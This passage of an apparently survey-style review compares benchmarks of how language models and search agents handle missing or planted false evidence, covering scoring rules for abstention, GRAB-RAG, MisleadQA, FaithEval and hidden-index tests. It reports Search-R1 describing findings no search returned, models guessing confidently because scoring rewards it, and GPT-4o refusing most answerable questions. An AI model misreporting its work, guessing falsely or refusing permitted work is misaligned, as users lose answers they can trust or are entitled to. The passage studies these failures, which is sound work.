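An agent can rank its answers well by confidence and still answer every question, so a good curve does not show that the agent uses its confidence to decide when to abstain. Including abstentions in the ranking can also distort the score. Setiawan counts an abstention as correct when the evidence is missing or misleading, but one of the systems tested, which checked the model's answer against its memory, gave every abstention a confidence of zero. This ranked correct abstentions below confident errors. The check cut the answer rate on misleading questions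 from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the area under the curve got slightly worse, going from 0.434 to 0.451.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention, so guessing always pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. They add that search does not remove the incentive, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Their remedy is a general form of Pham Van and Tran's scoring rule, with a confidence threshold *t* that the test's designers choose:

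- a correct answer earns 1;
- an abstention earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*).

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is above *t*.

For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6. Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which Moon corrects to 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds.

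The choice of *t* can change which agent scores higher. In the clean condition, the ordinary prompt produced eight correct and two wrong answers, and the cautious prompt produced six correct and one wrong. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the ordinary prompt scores 8 − 6 = 2 and the cautious prompt scores 6 − 3 = 3. With a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5), the ordinary prompt scores 8 − 2 = 6 and the cautious prompt scores 6 − 1 = 5.

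Other papers use the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. According to Moon, the later paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At any given threshold, all three versions rank agents the same way. Moon shows that, on the last scale, an agent's advantage over always abstaining is its coverage times the difference between its accuracy on the questions it answers and *t*. For the cautious prompt at *t* = 0.75, the advantage is 0.7 × (6/7 − 0.75) = 0.075.

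Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the prompt, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. But models may not follow it. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models on factual questions without documents. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at *t* = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have risen or stayed level. The models responded to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the size of the penalty. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper abstained more as *t* rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by never answering.

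Like plain accuracy, penalty scoring takes no account of where an answer came from.

### How public tests treat guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which amounts to penalty scoring at *t* = 0.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when the test came out.

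As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared with those from 2025.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. A low rate shows that a model declines when it does not know the answer, so even a model that knows little can have one. Judging from its net score and accuracy, Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the most knowledge, answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

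AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, not how it uses sources. A model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact may still repeat a false claim from a document, because the document supplies the missing answer.

### One score or a profile

People who choose between agents, or train them, eventually need a single score. Which agent scores higher can depend on the mix of conditions, as with Pham Van and Tran's scores. With equal weight on the clean, missing and misleading conditions, the invented agent's RAS is 0.58 and the always-abstaining agent's is 0.50. Without the clean condition, the always-abstaining agent scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.48. If 90% of questions were clean and 5% fell under each of the other conditions, the invented agent would score higher, at 0.77 to 0.08.

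Rousseau and colleagues treat RAS as a summary to publish alongside the full outcomes. This is better than publishing only the score, because readers can't recover the outcomes from a single score. If they have the number of runs with each outcome in each condition, they can work out most of these scores and apply the weights and penalties that suit a particular use.

Totals for each condition are still not enough to calculate FAC and conditional deference, because both depend on the agent's results on the same question in two runs. The invented agent had eight correct answers in the clean column and five planted answers in the misleading column. Those totals are consistent with a conditional deference from 3/8 to 5/8, so a test suite should publish its results question by question.

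## Experiments that give a model the same question with missing and with misleading passages

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, compares the effects of missing and misleading passages most directly. Three small models answer the same questions from different sets of five passages and cannot search for more. Since the question stays the same, any change in the response must come from the passages.

### Four sets of passages for each question

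Setiawan took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages.

| Condition | The five passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | True passages that hold the answer, repeated to fill five places | Answer |
| Degraded | True passages in three places, irrelevant ones in two | Answer |
| Missing | Five irrelevant passages | Abstain |
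| Misleading | One edited passage and four irrelevant ones | Abstain |

The irrelevant passages are close to the topic because they are the ones a search tool ranked highest among passages without the answer. The missing and misleading conditions therefore differ in only one of the five passages.

A program edits the passage using an entity swap like that of Longpre and colleagues, replacing the answer with something of the same type (such as a person, place or organisation) from elsewhere in the dataset. If the answer is a year, the program shifts it by 10, 20 or 30 years. For example, it changes the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997. The program then checks that the original answer no longer appears. It found a clean swap for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items, so the misleading condition leaves out the rest.

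The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Setiawan tried five abstention policies with each of them:

- The basic prompt tells the model to use only the passages.
- The abstention prompt also tells it to abstain if they do not contain enough information.
- The reasoning prompt asks it to work through whether the passages are sufficient before deciding.
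- The memory check compares the answer under the abstention prompt with the model's closed-book answer, and abstains if the two differ.
- The contradiction check uses a second model to test whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer, and abstains if one does.

Both checks keep the first answer if the closed-book run produced no answer or a low-confidence one.

### Results under the abstention prompt

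| Model | Questions | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Share of misleading answers that repeat the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% | 69.4% |
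| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% | 51.6% |

On the questions that allowed a swap, the models answered at most 1% when the evidence was missing and an average of 41.6% when it was misleading. The answer rate also rose in every other combination of model, dataset and policy.

Of the answers to misleading questions, 63% repeated the planted answer, 3% were correct and the rest were wrong in other ways. Llama gave the planted answer to about half of all the misleading Natural Questions items (68% of 74.3%). The true rates may be higher, because Setiawan counted a repetition only if the reply contained the whole planted name. "Archer" instead of "Anne Archer" would count as a different wrong answer.

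All three models answered far fewer questions with misleading passages on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the link between the two facts, and that models detect the break. A simpler explanation is that the models abstained because part of the evidence was missing. A HotpotQA question has two true passages, but the misleading condition includes only one of them, in edited form, so many of these questions may lack evidence. The Natural Questions results are therefore a cleaner test of how models respond to misleading passages.

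### What the other policies changed

Lost answers in the next table are Setiawan's false abstention cost (FAC). The abstention prompt is the reference for this measure, so it has no lost answers in the supportive condition.

| Policy | Misleading questions answered | Answers lost, supportive | Answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 41.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
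| Reasoning prompt | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning barely helped, and some of its small gain came from abstaining more often in general.

The memory check kept the answer rate low, but it also removed half of the answers that the models could get right. These models often have the wrong answer in memory, or none, so the check often rejected a true passage because it contradicted a wrong answer in memory. The check also barely changed Phi-4-mini's rate on HotpotQA, which went from 13.6% to 13.0%. Phi-4-mini had declined to answer 95% of those questions closed-book, so for those the check had no answer to compare with the passage.

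To find out how many of the lost answers were due to the model's bad memory, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer in place of the model's own. A deployed system would not have the true answer, so this was a diagnostic, and it was run only on Llama with Natural Questions. Lost answers in the supportive condition fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading questions barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. Bad memory therefore explains most of the lost answers when every passage is true.

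In the degraded condition, however, the check discarded 58.3% of the answers, even though it had the right answer and the true passages were present. Setiawan suspects that it treats irrelevant passages as contradictions. If so, some of its abstentions on misleading questions are also false alarms, because four of the five passages there are irrelevant, so the check may be worse at detecting false passages than its 14.0% suggests.

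### How far the result extends

The broken swaps, 13% of those audited, did not cause the effect. One of them replaced the Dutch Empire with "Samuel Adams Brewery" in a description of a conflict with the Republic of Indonesia. When the analysis included only the other audited swaps, the average answer rate across all policies rose slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%. One author did all the labelling, and no one else checked it.

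Questions that allowed a clean swap were also easier than the rest. With supportive passages, accuracy was 22.6 points higher on them in Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher in HotpotQA. Setiawan argues that this makes the result conservative, because the models failed even on easy questions. Requiring a clean swap also restricts the result to questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number. A false explanation or a misleading comparison might be easier or harder to detect.

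### Adding a passage with the true answer

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) added the contradicting passage that GRAB-RAG lacks. They gave 959 multiple-choice questions to six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each question has a true passage with the right answer and two misleading passages that support the same wrong answer. One misleading passage is false, and the other is true but about a different time, place or entity. If the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, this second passage might give the figure for 1 January 2016. Every question includes "Insufficient information" as an option.

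The table shows how often models chose the supported wrong answer on questions that they had answered correctly closed-book.

| Passages | False passage | True passage about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 75.4% | 29.3% |
| With the true answer as well, averaged over both orders | 21.0% | 0.9% |

Adding a passage with the right answer almost eliminated the errors caused by irrelevant passages, but about a quarter of the errors caused by false passages remained. When models saw both a true and a false passage, they chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time if the false one came first and 3.9% if the true one did. A test that uses only one order could therefore make the same model look either reliable or easily misled. These rates probably understate how often false passages mislead models, because in every case the model's own memory supported the true passage.

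When Wang, Chu and colleagues asked models directly whether passages about something else applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of them as out of scope. Even on questions where they had recognised the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved these errors, mainly because models abstained, but it lowered accuracy even when the right passage was provided.

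The RAMDocs dataset combines several of these problems in one set of documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built it around 500 ambiguous queries, such as one about Michael Jordan, who could be the basketball player or the professor. Each query has up to three valid answers, and its documents include up to two that are false and up to two that are irrelevant. A response passes only if it gives every valid answer and no wrong one. With an ordinary prompt, the best of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 32.6% of the time.

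This score does not measure how much harm the false documents did, because a response that omits the professor also fails. The researchers isolated that harm in a separate test on 200 of the queries. They kept one document for each of two valid answers and added one to three documents promoting the same false answer. The ordinary prompt's score fell by 46%. They also had separate copies of the model each read one document and then debate, which raised Llama's score on the full set only to 34.4%.

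### Missing evidence in other suites

Other fixed-passage tests have found much higher failure rates than GRAB-RAG, in which small models seemed to handle missing evidence well. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented an early test suite, RGB, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave six models five documents per question and told them to decline if the documents lacked the answer. When no document contained it, the best model declined only 45% of the time. In a separate test with false documents, ChatGPT's accuracy on English questions fell from 89% without documents to 9% with them, despite a warning that documents might contain errors. The two failures cannot be compared because the first test used recent news and the second used facts that ChatGPT already knew.

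*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) also uses different questions for missing and false evidence. It has about 2,400 questions whose passages lack the answer, 1,500 whose passages contradict each other and 1,000 science questions with a passage supporting a false answer. Across the 18 models tested, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 13.6 to 68.4 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to reply "unknown" in that case. On the science questions, GPT-4o was right 96.3% of the time without a passage. With one, it gave the passage's false answer, which *FaithEval* counts as a success, 47.5% of the time.

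Step-by-step reasoning improved results in FaithEval when the answer was missing or the passages disagreed. This fits with its failure in GRAB-RAG, since careful reading can reveal a gap or a contradiction but not a lone false statement. Warnings had a drawback here too, as telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of defects. It uses 176 kinds of edit, at three levels of severity, to make answerable questions ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or otherwise defective. The model should still answer at the mildest level, but at the other two it should refuse and give the right reason. Among the leading models tested, the best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with a single document (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). Extra reasoning added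 less than one point for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Models identified missing information more easily than any other defect, partly because they also applied that label to other defects. A high refusal rate could also be misleading. On the single-document questions, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for refusal, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. A close reader of the question and documents could spot every defect in RefusalBench, so it does not test whether models detect a fluent false statement that nothing else in the material contradicts.

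Differences in format may explain some of the gap between these suites and GRAB-RAG, where every reply had to begin by choosing "answer" or "abstain", but training also matters. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions from four datasets, removing the supporting passages and leaving related ones in place. When prompted to abstain, the model still answered 33% of these questions on average, and nearly all the questions from one dataset. After being trained only on answering from good evidence, it answered all of them. The researchers then added training examples that paired the same questions with passages that didn't support an answer and the reply "Insufficient information". The model then answered none of the unsupported questions, and its accuracy on supported ones stayed at 66%. When the added examples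 instead used passages from unrelated questions, it still answered 67% of the unsupported ones. The distractors came mainly from keyword search, so these results tell us more about missing passages than about planted falsehoods.

### Larger and newer models

Setiawan's models are small, and evidence on larger models is less direct. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, gave models well-written but false passages. On questions about founding years, GPT-5 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in roughly 60% to 66% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 79%.

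In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several 2026 models with worked examples instead of retrieved passages. They showed each model several examples of a pseudoscientific rule, with hints that it was only someone's personal theory, and then asked for the real answer to a new case. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 49.6% of the time and followed the false rule 40.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the false rule 81.9% of the time. Among Qwen3 models without further training, larger ones were slightly worse at resisting the rule. These results suggest that newer models can still be misled. They don't show how those models would score on GRAB-RAG, because repeated examples put more pressure on a model than one edited passage, and the test has no condition with missing evidence.

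### What fixed passages can and cannot show

When the passages are fixed, an experimenter can change one document and attribute any change in answers to it. In GRAB-RAG, swapping one irrelevant passage for the edited one raised Llama's answer rate on Natural Questions from zero to 74.3%. If each model had chosen its own searches, this increase would be harder to attribute to the edited passage, because the models would also have read different documents.

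The same control prevents models from searching again, which is the choice that matters most for a research agent. The models in GRAB-RAG could only answer or abstain, while an agent that read about Anne Archer could search for her recordings. Muhamed and colleagues also note that their test leaves out the interaction with retrieval.

These experiments fix *r* in the *DRNoise* equation, the chance that an agent obtains a refutation before it stops. It is zero when the false passage appears alone. If the passage with the true answer counts as a refutation, *r* is one when both appear. *MisleadQA* therefore estimates the other two quantities: 75.4% for *δ*₀, adoption without a refutation, and 21.0% for *δ*₁, adoption with one. An agent with those rates would adopt the false answer in 43% of runs if it found the true passage 60% of the time, and in 26% if it found it 90% of the time. Only an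 experiment in which the agent does its own searching can show which of these two results is more realistic.

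## Experiments that remove the answer from the sources

A test of missing evidence compares passages that support an answer with passages that do not. If the two sets also differ in some other way, such as length, a system can tell them apart without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) describe three ways to build pairs of supporting and non-supporting passages, and they measure the clues that each method leaves.

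### Deletion, substitution and question swap

Their example is the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director and another gives 1969 as his birth year, so together they are sufficient. Each row of the table shows a different way to make them insufficient.

| Method | Question | Passages | What is missing | Clue left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
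| Deletion | When was the director born? | The director's name | Birth year | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | The director's name; an award the film won in 2019 | Birth year | The new passage may look out of place |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | The director's name; the birth year | Birthplace | The wording of the question |

Chen and colleagues measured a clue by using it to rank the two sides of each pair and counting how often the sufficient side ranked higher. Ties count as half, so a useless clue scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

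The difficulty of a question-swap test depends almost entirely on the new question. On SQuAD 2.0, a method that detects unanswerable questions by the share of a question's words that appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions had nothing to do with the passage, but only 0.573 when annotators had written them about that passage. A program that only counts words could therefore pass a test built from unrelated questions.

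Passage count alone scored 0.891 on IIRC, a dataset in which each question comes with its own evidence. For deletion, the researchers instead used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. Its evidence sets range from one to 120 passages, so it is hard to notice when one or two are missing, and passage count scored 0.563.

Substituting passages keeps their number fixed but can introduce a different clue. In HotpotQA, the substitutes covered a median of 4.6% of the question's words (giving rare words more weight), compared with 44.8% for the passages they replaced. A check that used only the worst-matching passage in each set scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both the original and substituted sets lowered this score to 0.510, because one of the added passages was usually the worst match in both. But a simple classifier that read the passages without the question still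 scored 0.743. It could not have been judging whether the passages were enough to answer the question, so the substitutes must have differed in other ways too.

Such clues can also inflate the scores of a system built to detect missing evidence. RINSE, a detector that Chen and colleagues assembled from three small models, averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On IIRC, RINSE scored 0.926 overall but only 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages, where GPT-6 Luna scored 0.774. GPT-6 Luna's average is probably too low, because the model gave only yes-or-no labels and gave both members the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs.

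The same study tested whether models notice missing evidence when they write answers. Twelve open models received 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases from the six datasets and were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (the tiny SmolLM2-135M) of the insufficient cases. Some also refused many of the sufficient cases. Qwen3-0.6B refused 29.7% of them and still answered 53.7% of the insufficient ones. The much larger Qwen3-32B answered nearly as many insufficient cases, 48.7%, but refused only 11.7% of the sufficient ones.

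These answer rates are far above the 1% or less in GRAB-RAG's missing condition. One likely reason is that GRAB-RAG removed every true passage, while many of these cases keep part of the evidence or use a question about something the passage nearly covers.

### Sorting questions without removing anything

Joren and colleagues left existing datasets intact and sorted the questions by whether their passages contained enough information to answer them. People first labelled 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so the researchers used it to sort 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers changing facts, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of questions that combine several facts. The passages supplied with MuSiQue were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions taken from it.

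This method captures gaps that arise naturally and avoids the clues that editing leaves. However, the sufficient and insufficient groups contain different questions, so a difference in accuracy may partly reflect how hard the questions are.

Leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of these answers, but they found other causes. A model has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes/no question. Some passages supply part of the answer and the model can infer the rest, and a few passages were wrongly labelled insufficient. On the 115 human-labelled cases, which depended more on the passages, five models answered only 8% to 23% of the insufficient ones correctly. They abstained on 50% to 73% and gave wrong answers to 15% to 40%. The choice of questions can therefore affect whether models seem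 to know the answers or to guess when they should abstain.

Supplying passages also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, since many passages contained the answer.

Training a model to abstain did not work here. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient passages. Its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Li, Guo and colleagues later had much more success with examples that showed the same question with passages that supported an answer and with passages that did not. That contrast may teach a model to check the evidence.

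### Removing articles from a searchable index

A test of how research agents handle missing evidence has to remove the answer from everything they can search. Chandradevan and colleagues ran each question twice on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the index intact and once with the question's source articles hidden. This removed about 30 passages per question, but the search tool still returned a full list of results.

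Hiding the source articles often left the answer in other passages. Of the 748 Natural Questions items that had passed every earlier check, only 257 had no answer left among the next 50 results. For HotpotQA, it was 783 of 1,634, and the researchers used 300 of those. They had already dropped questions with yes/no, numeric or very short answers. The software also hid any other passage that contained the answer. It did this in 27% of searches, most often for Claude models, which tended to search for an answer they already suspected. A scan of all 266,969 passages that agents received found none containing the answer.

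The next table gives the results with the articles hidden. In each cell, the first figure is for the 257 Natural Questions items and the second for the 300 HotpotQA items.

| Agent | Abstained | Wrong | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% / 12.3% | 79.0% / 84.3% | 4.3% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% / 41.3% | 69.6% / 55.0% | 5.8% / 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% / 40.7% | 50.6% / 48.7% | 14.8% / 9.3% |
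| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 2.3% | 35.0% / 47.7% | 35.0% / 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 2.0% | 52.9% / 49.7% | 41.6% / 41.3% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 94.2% / 97.0% | 5.1% / 3.0% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer, including 29% of Sonnet 5.5's runs on Natural Questions. The percentages of wrong answers are upper limits, because a program compared the text of each answer with a list of accepted answers and could mark a correct answer wrong if it was worded differently.

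Opus 5.5 was the most accurate agent on the intact index, but when the articles were removed, only Search-R1 abstained less often. Without a source, Opus 5.5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly and about half incorrectly.

An agent can be built to abstain when a source is missing. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers. The component that reads the papers must quote a supporting sentence before it returns an answer. When the researchers removed the source paper, the assistant running on Qwen models abstained on about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and on eight in ten with gpt-oss-20b. The models may also have memorized fewer of the answers, because details in specialist papers are more obscure than facts on Wikipedia. The test was valid only with outside network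 access switched off, since the assistant could otherwise have found the missing paper online.

### Telling the agent that nothing was found

Chandradevan and colleagues then changed what the search tool returned. When they hid the source articles, the agent received no passages, only a short message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

For the two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5, this raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. These agents could evidently act on missing evidence once the tool reported it. The wording mattered most for Haiku 4.5, which abstained on 34.2% of the Natural Questions items with this message and on 69.6% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A low-confidence warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had little effect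 on any of the three models.

The message hardly changed how often the newer Claude models abstained. Opus 5.5 went from 0.4% to 2.7% abstention on Natural Questions and from 2.0% to 4.7% on HotpotQA, and Sonnet 5.5's rate rose by less than two points on each. Search-R1, which was trained with a reward for matching the right answer and none for "unknown", still answered almost every question. In 72% of its wrong answers after the message, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes' father was after four consecutive searches had returned only the message.

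The experiment shows how agents respond to a perfect warning, because the software sent it on exactly the questions whose articles had been removed. A real search tool has no such information and can make mistakes. With Qwen3-8B, a detector based on search scores sent the warning on 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of the HotpotQA ones. A language model that judged each passage raised these rates to 61% and 71%, but it also sent the warning on about 30% of the questions that the index could answer.

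### Whether a correct answer from memory is a failure

The instructions in this experiment were to answer using the search tool and to write "unknown" if the agent could not answer. Opus 5.5 could often answer from memory. Those answers are hard to call failures under this wording, although "using the search tool" could mean that the answer has to come from the search.

In another version, Chandradevan and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unknown" whenever the search results contained no evidence for an answer. This removes the ambiguity, because any unsupported answer now violates the instruction, even if it is correct. Opus 5.5's abstention rate rose to 21.4% on Natural Questions and 20.0% on HotpotQA, a far larger effect than the tool's message had.

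Most of the answers it stopped giving were correct. On Natural Questions, correct answers from memory fell by 19.4 points and wrong ones by 2.3. On HotpotQA, correct answers fell by 12.3 points and wrong ones by 5.7. This is a clear loss if the test scores correctness but an improvement if it requires answers to be grounded in the sources, so the instruction has to match the scoring rule.

The choice of rule should depend on what the user needs. Someone who wants a quick fact may be happy with an answer from memory, while someone compiling the results of drug trials needs a source for each figure. Even the first user has reason for caution, because fewer than half of the answers that Opus 5.5 gave under the original instructions were correct, and the user could not tell from the search results which ones were. An agent could also give the remembered answer and add that it found no source.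 A test suite should record this response separately, because the user gets both the answer and a warning.

Other experiments confirm that how well models handle unanswerable questions depends heavily on their instructions. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave searching agents a fixed written hint about unanswerable questions. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of acceptable responses to such questions rose from 19.5% to 60.7%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 51.0% to 44.7%. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) removed or corrupted the evidence in questions that combine images and text. On exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable ones with an ordinary prompt and on 41.7% when the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers.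 An abstention rate therefore means little unless the prompt is published with it.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models abstained when evidence was absent but tried to interpret it when it was degraded or contradictory. Removing a document may therefore be an easier test than leaving a damaged copy in place.

### The cost of searching for what does not exist

Some questions have no answer in any collection, and an agent can spend a long time looking for one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or are underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

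Their measure, tokens per correctness, divides the total cost of all runs by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. The cost of one run is

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches.

If an agent generates 300 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches three times, the run's weighted total is 300 + 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,800. If half of such runs end correctly, the average is 5,600 per correct response.

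Giving nine models a search tool doubled their average from 382 to 765. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, and the other eight lost an average of about 2.5 points. The evidence that search makes models more expensive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them much worse at abstaining.

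Most models incurred their highest costs when they answered unanswerable questions, because they kept searching for support that did not exist. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its answer accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but it became worse at abstaining and its costs kept rising. A deep research version of the model had a cost of about 38,900 per correct response, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

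Part of the difficulty is that documents seldom state that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that there was no answer, compared with 16% to 20% when it all appeared to support one. These groups contain different questions, so the documents may not be the only cause of the gap. Adding ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search tool ranked them too low. A test suite could separate missing evidence from explicit evidence that the answer is unknown by deleting the drug trial's registry record in one condition and, in another, replacing it with a notice that the sponsor never reported enrolment.

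### Kinds of unanswerable request

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, software that writes unanswerable requests for any document collection. To write a relevant question that the collection does not answer, the software searches recent news for topics in the collection, writes a question from a news article, and checks that no retrieved passage answers it. For the other kinds of unanswerable request, a model writes a request based on a document in the collection and checks that it fits the definition of that kind.

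The main score is the share of responses that are acceptable for the given request. For example, asking for clarification is acceptable when a request is underspecified, but not when someone asks a text-only system for a photo. The last column gives the range across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro on two datasets.

| Kind of request | Example | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?" | 17–70% |
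| False premise | The opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia, where none exists | 73–94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46–83% |
| Wrong medium | A request for a photo | 16–90% |
| Unsafe | A harmful request related to the documents | 52–94% |
| Outside the collection | A relevant question that the documents do not answer | 77–97% |

An average over these kinds would be a poor measure of how systems handle missing evidence. Declining an unsafe request does not depend on whether the documents contain the answer, and declining to show a photo depends on the system's format. Questions outside the collection are the closest match to a missing document. The high scores on them may partly reflect how the software generates the questions, because passages retrieved for a question about recent news may be obviously unrelated. The word-overlap clue exposed the same weakness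 in SQuAD 2.0.

Peng and colleagues also compared prompts. On MuSiQue, a more cautious prompt raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 61.7% to 85.8%, but lowered correct answers to answerable questions from 49.0% to 44.0%. The strictest prompt raised acceptable responses by only another 2.2 points, and correct answers fell to 16.0%.

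## Experiments that add one false document to what an agent can search

Two experiments from 2026 ran agents on the same questions with and without one extra false document, leaving all the true documents in place. In both, the stronger models lost most of their correct answers when the false document was added. Unlike the models in GRAB-RAG, these agents could search again after reading a false claim, and true documents were available to find. *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) put the false document at the top of the first search. *DRNoise* let the search tool rank it like any other document but spread the true information across many records.

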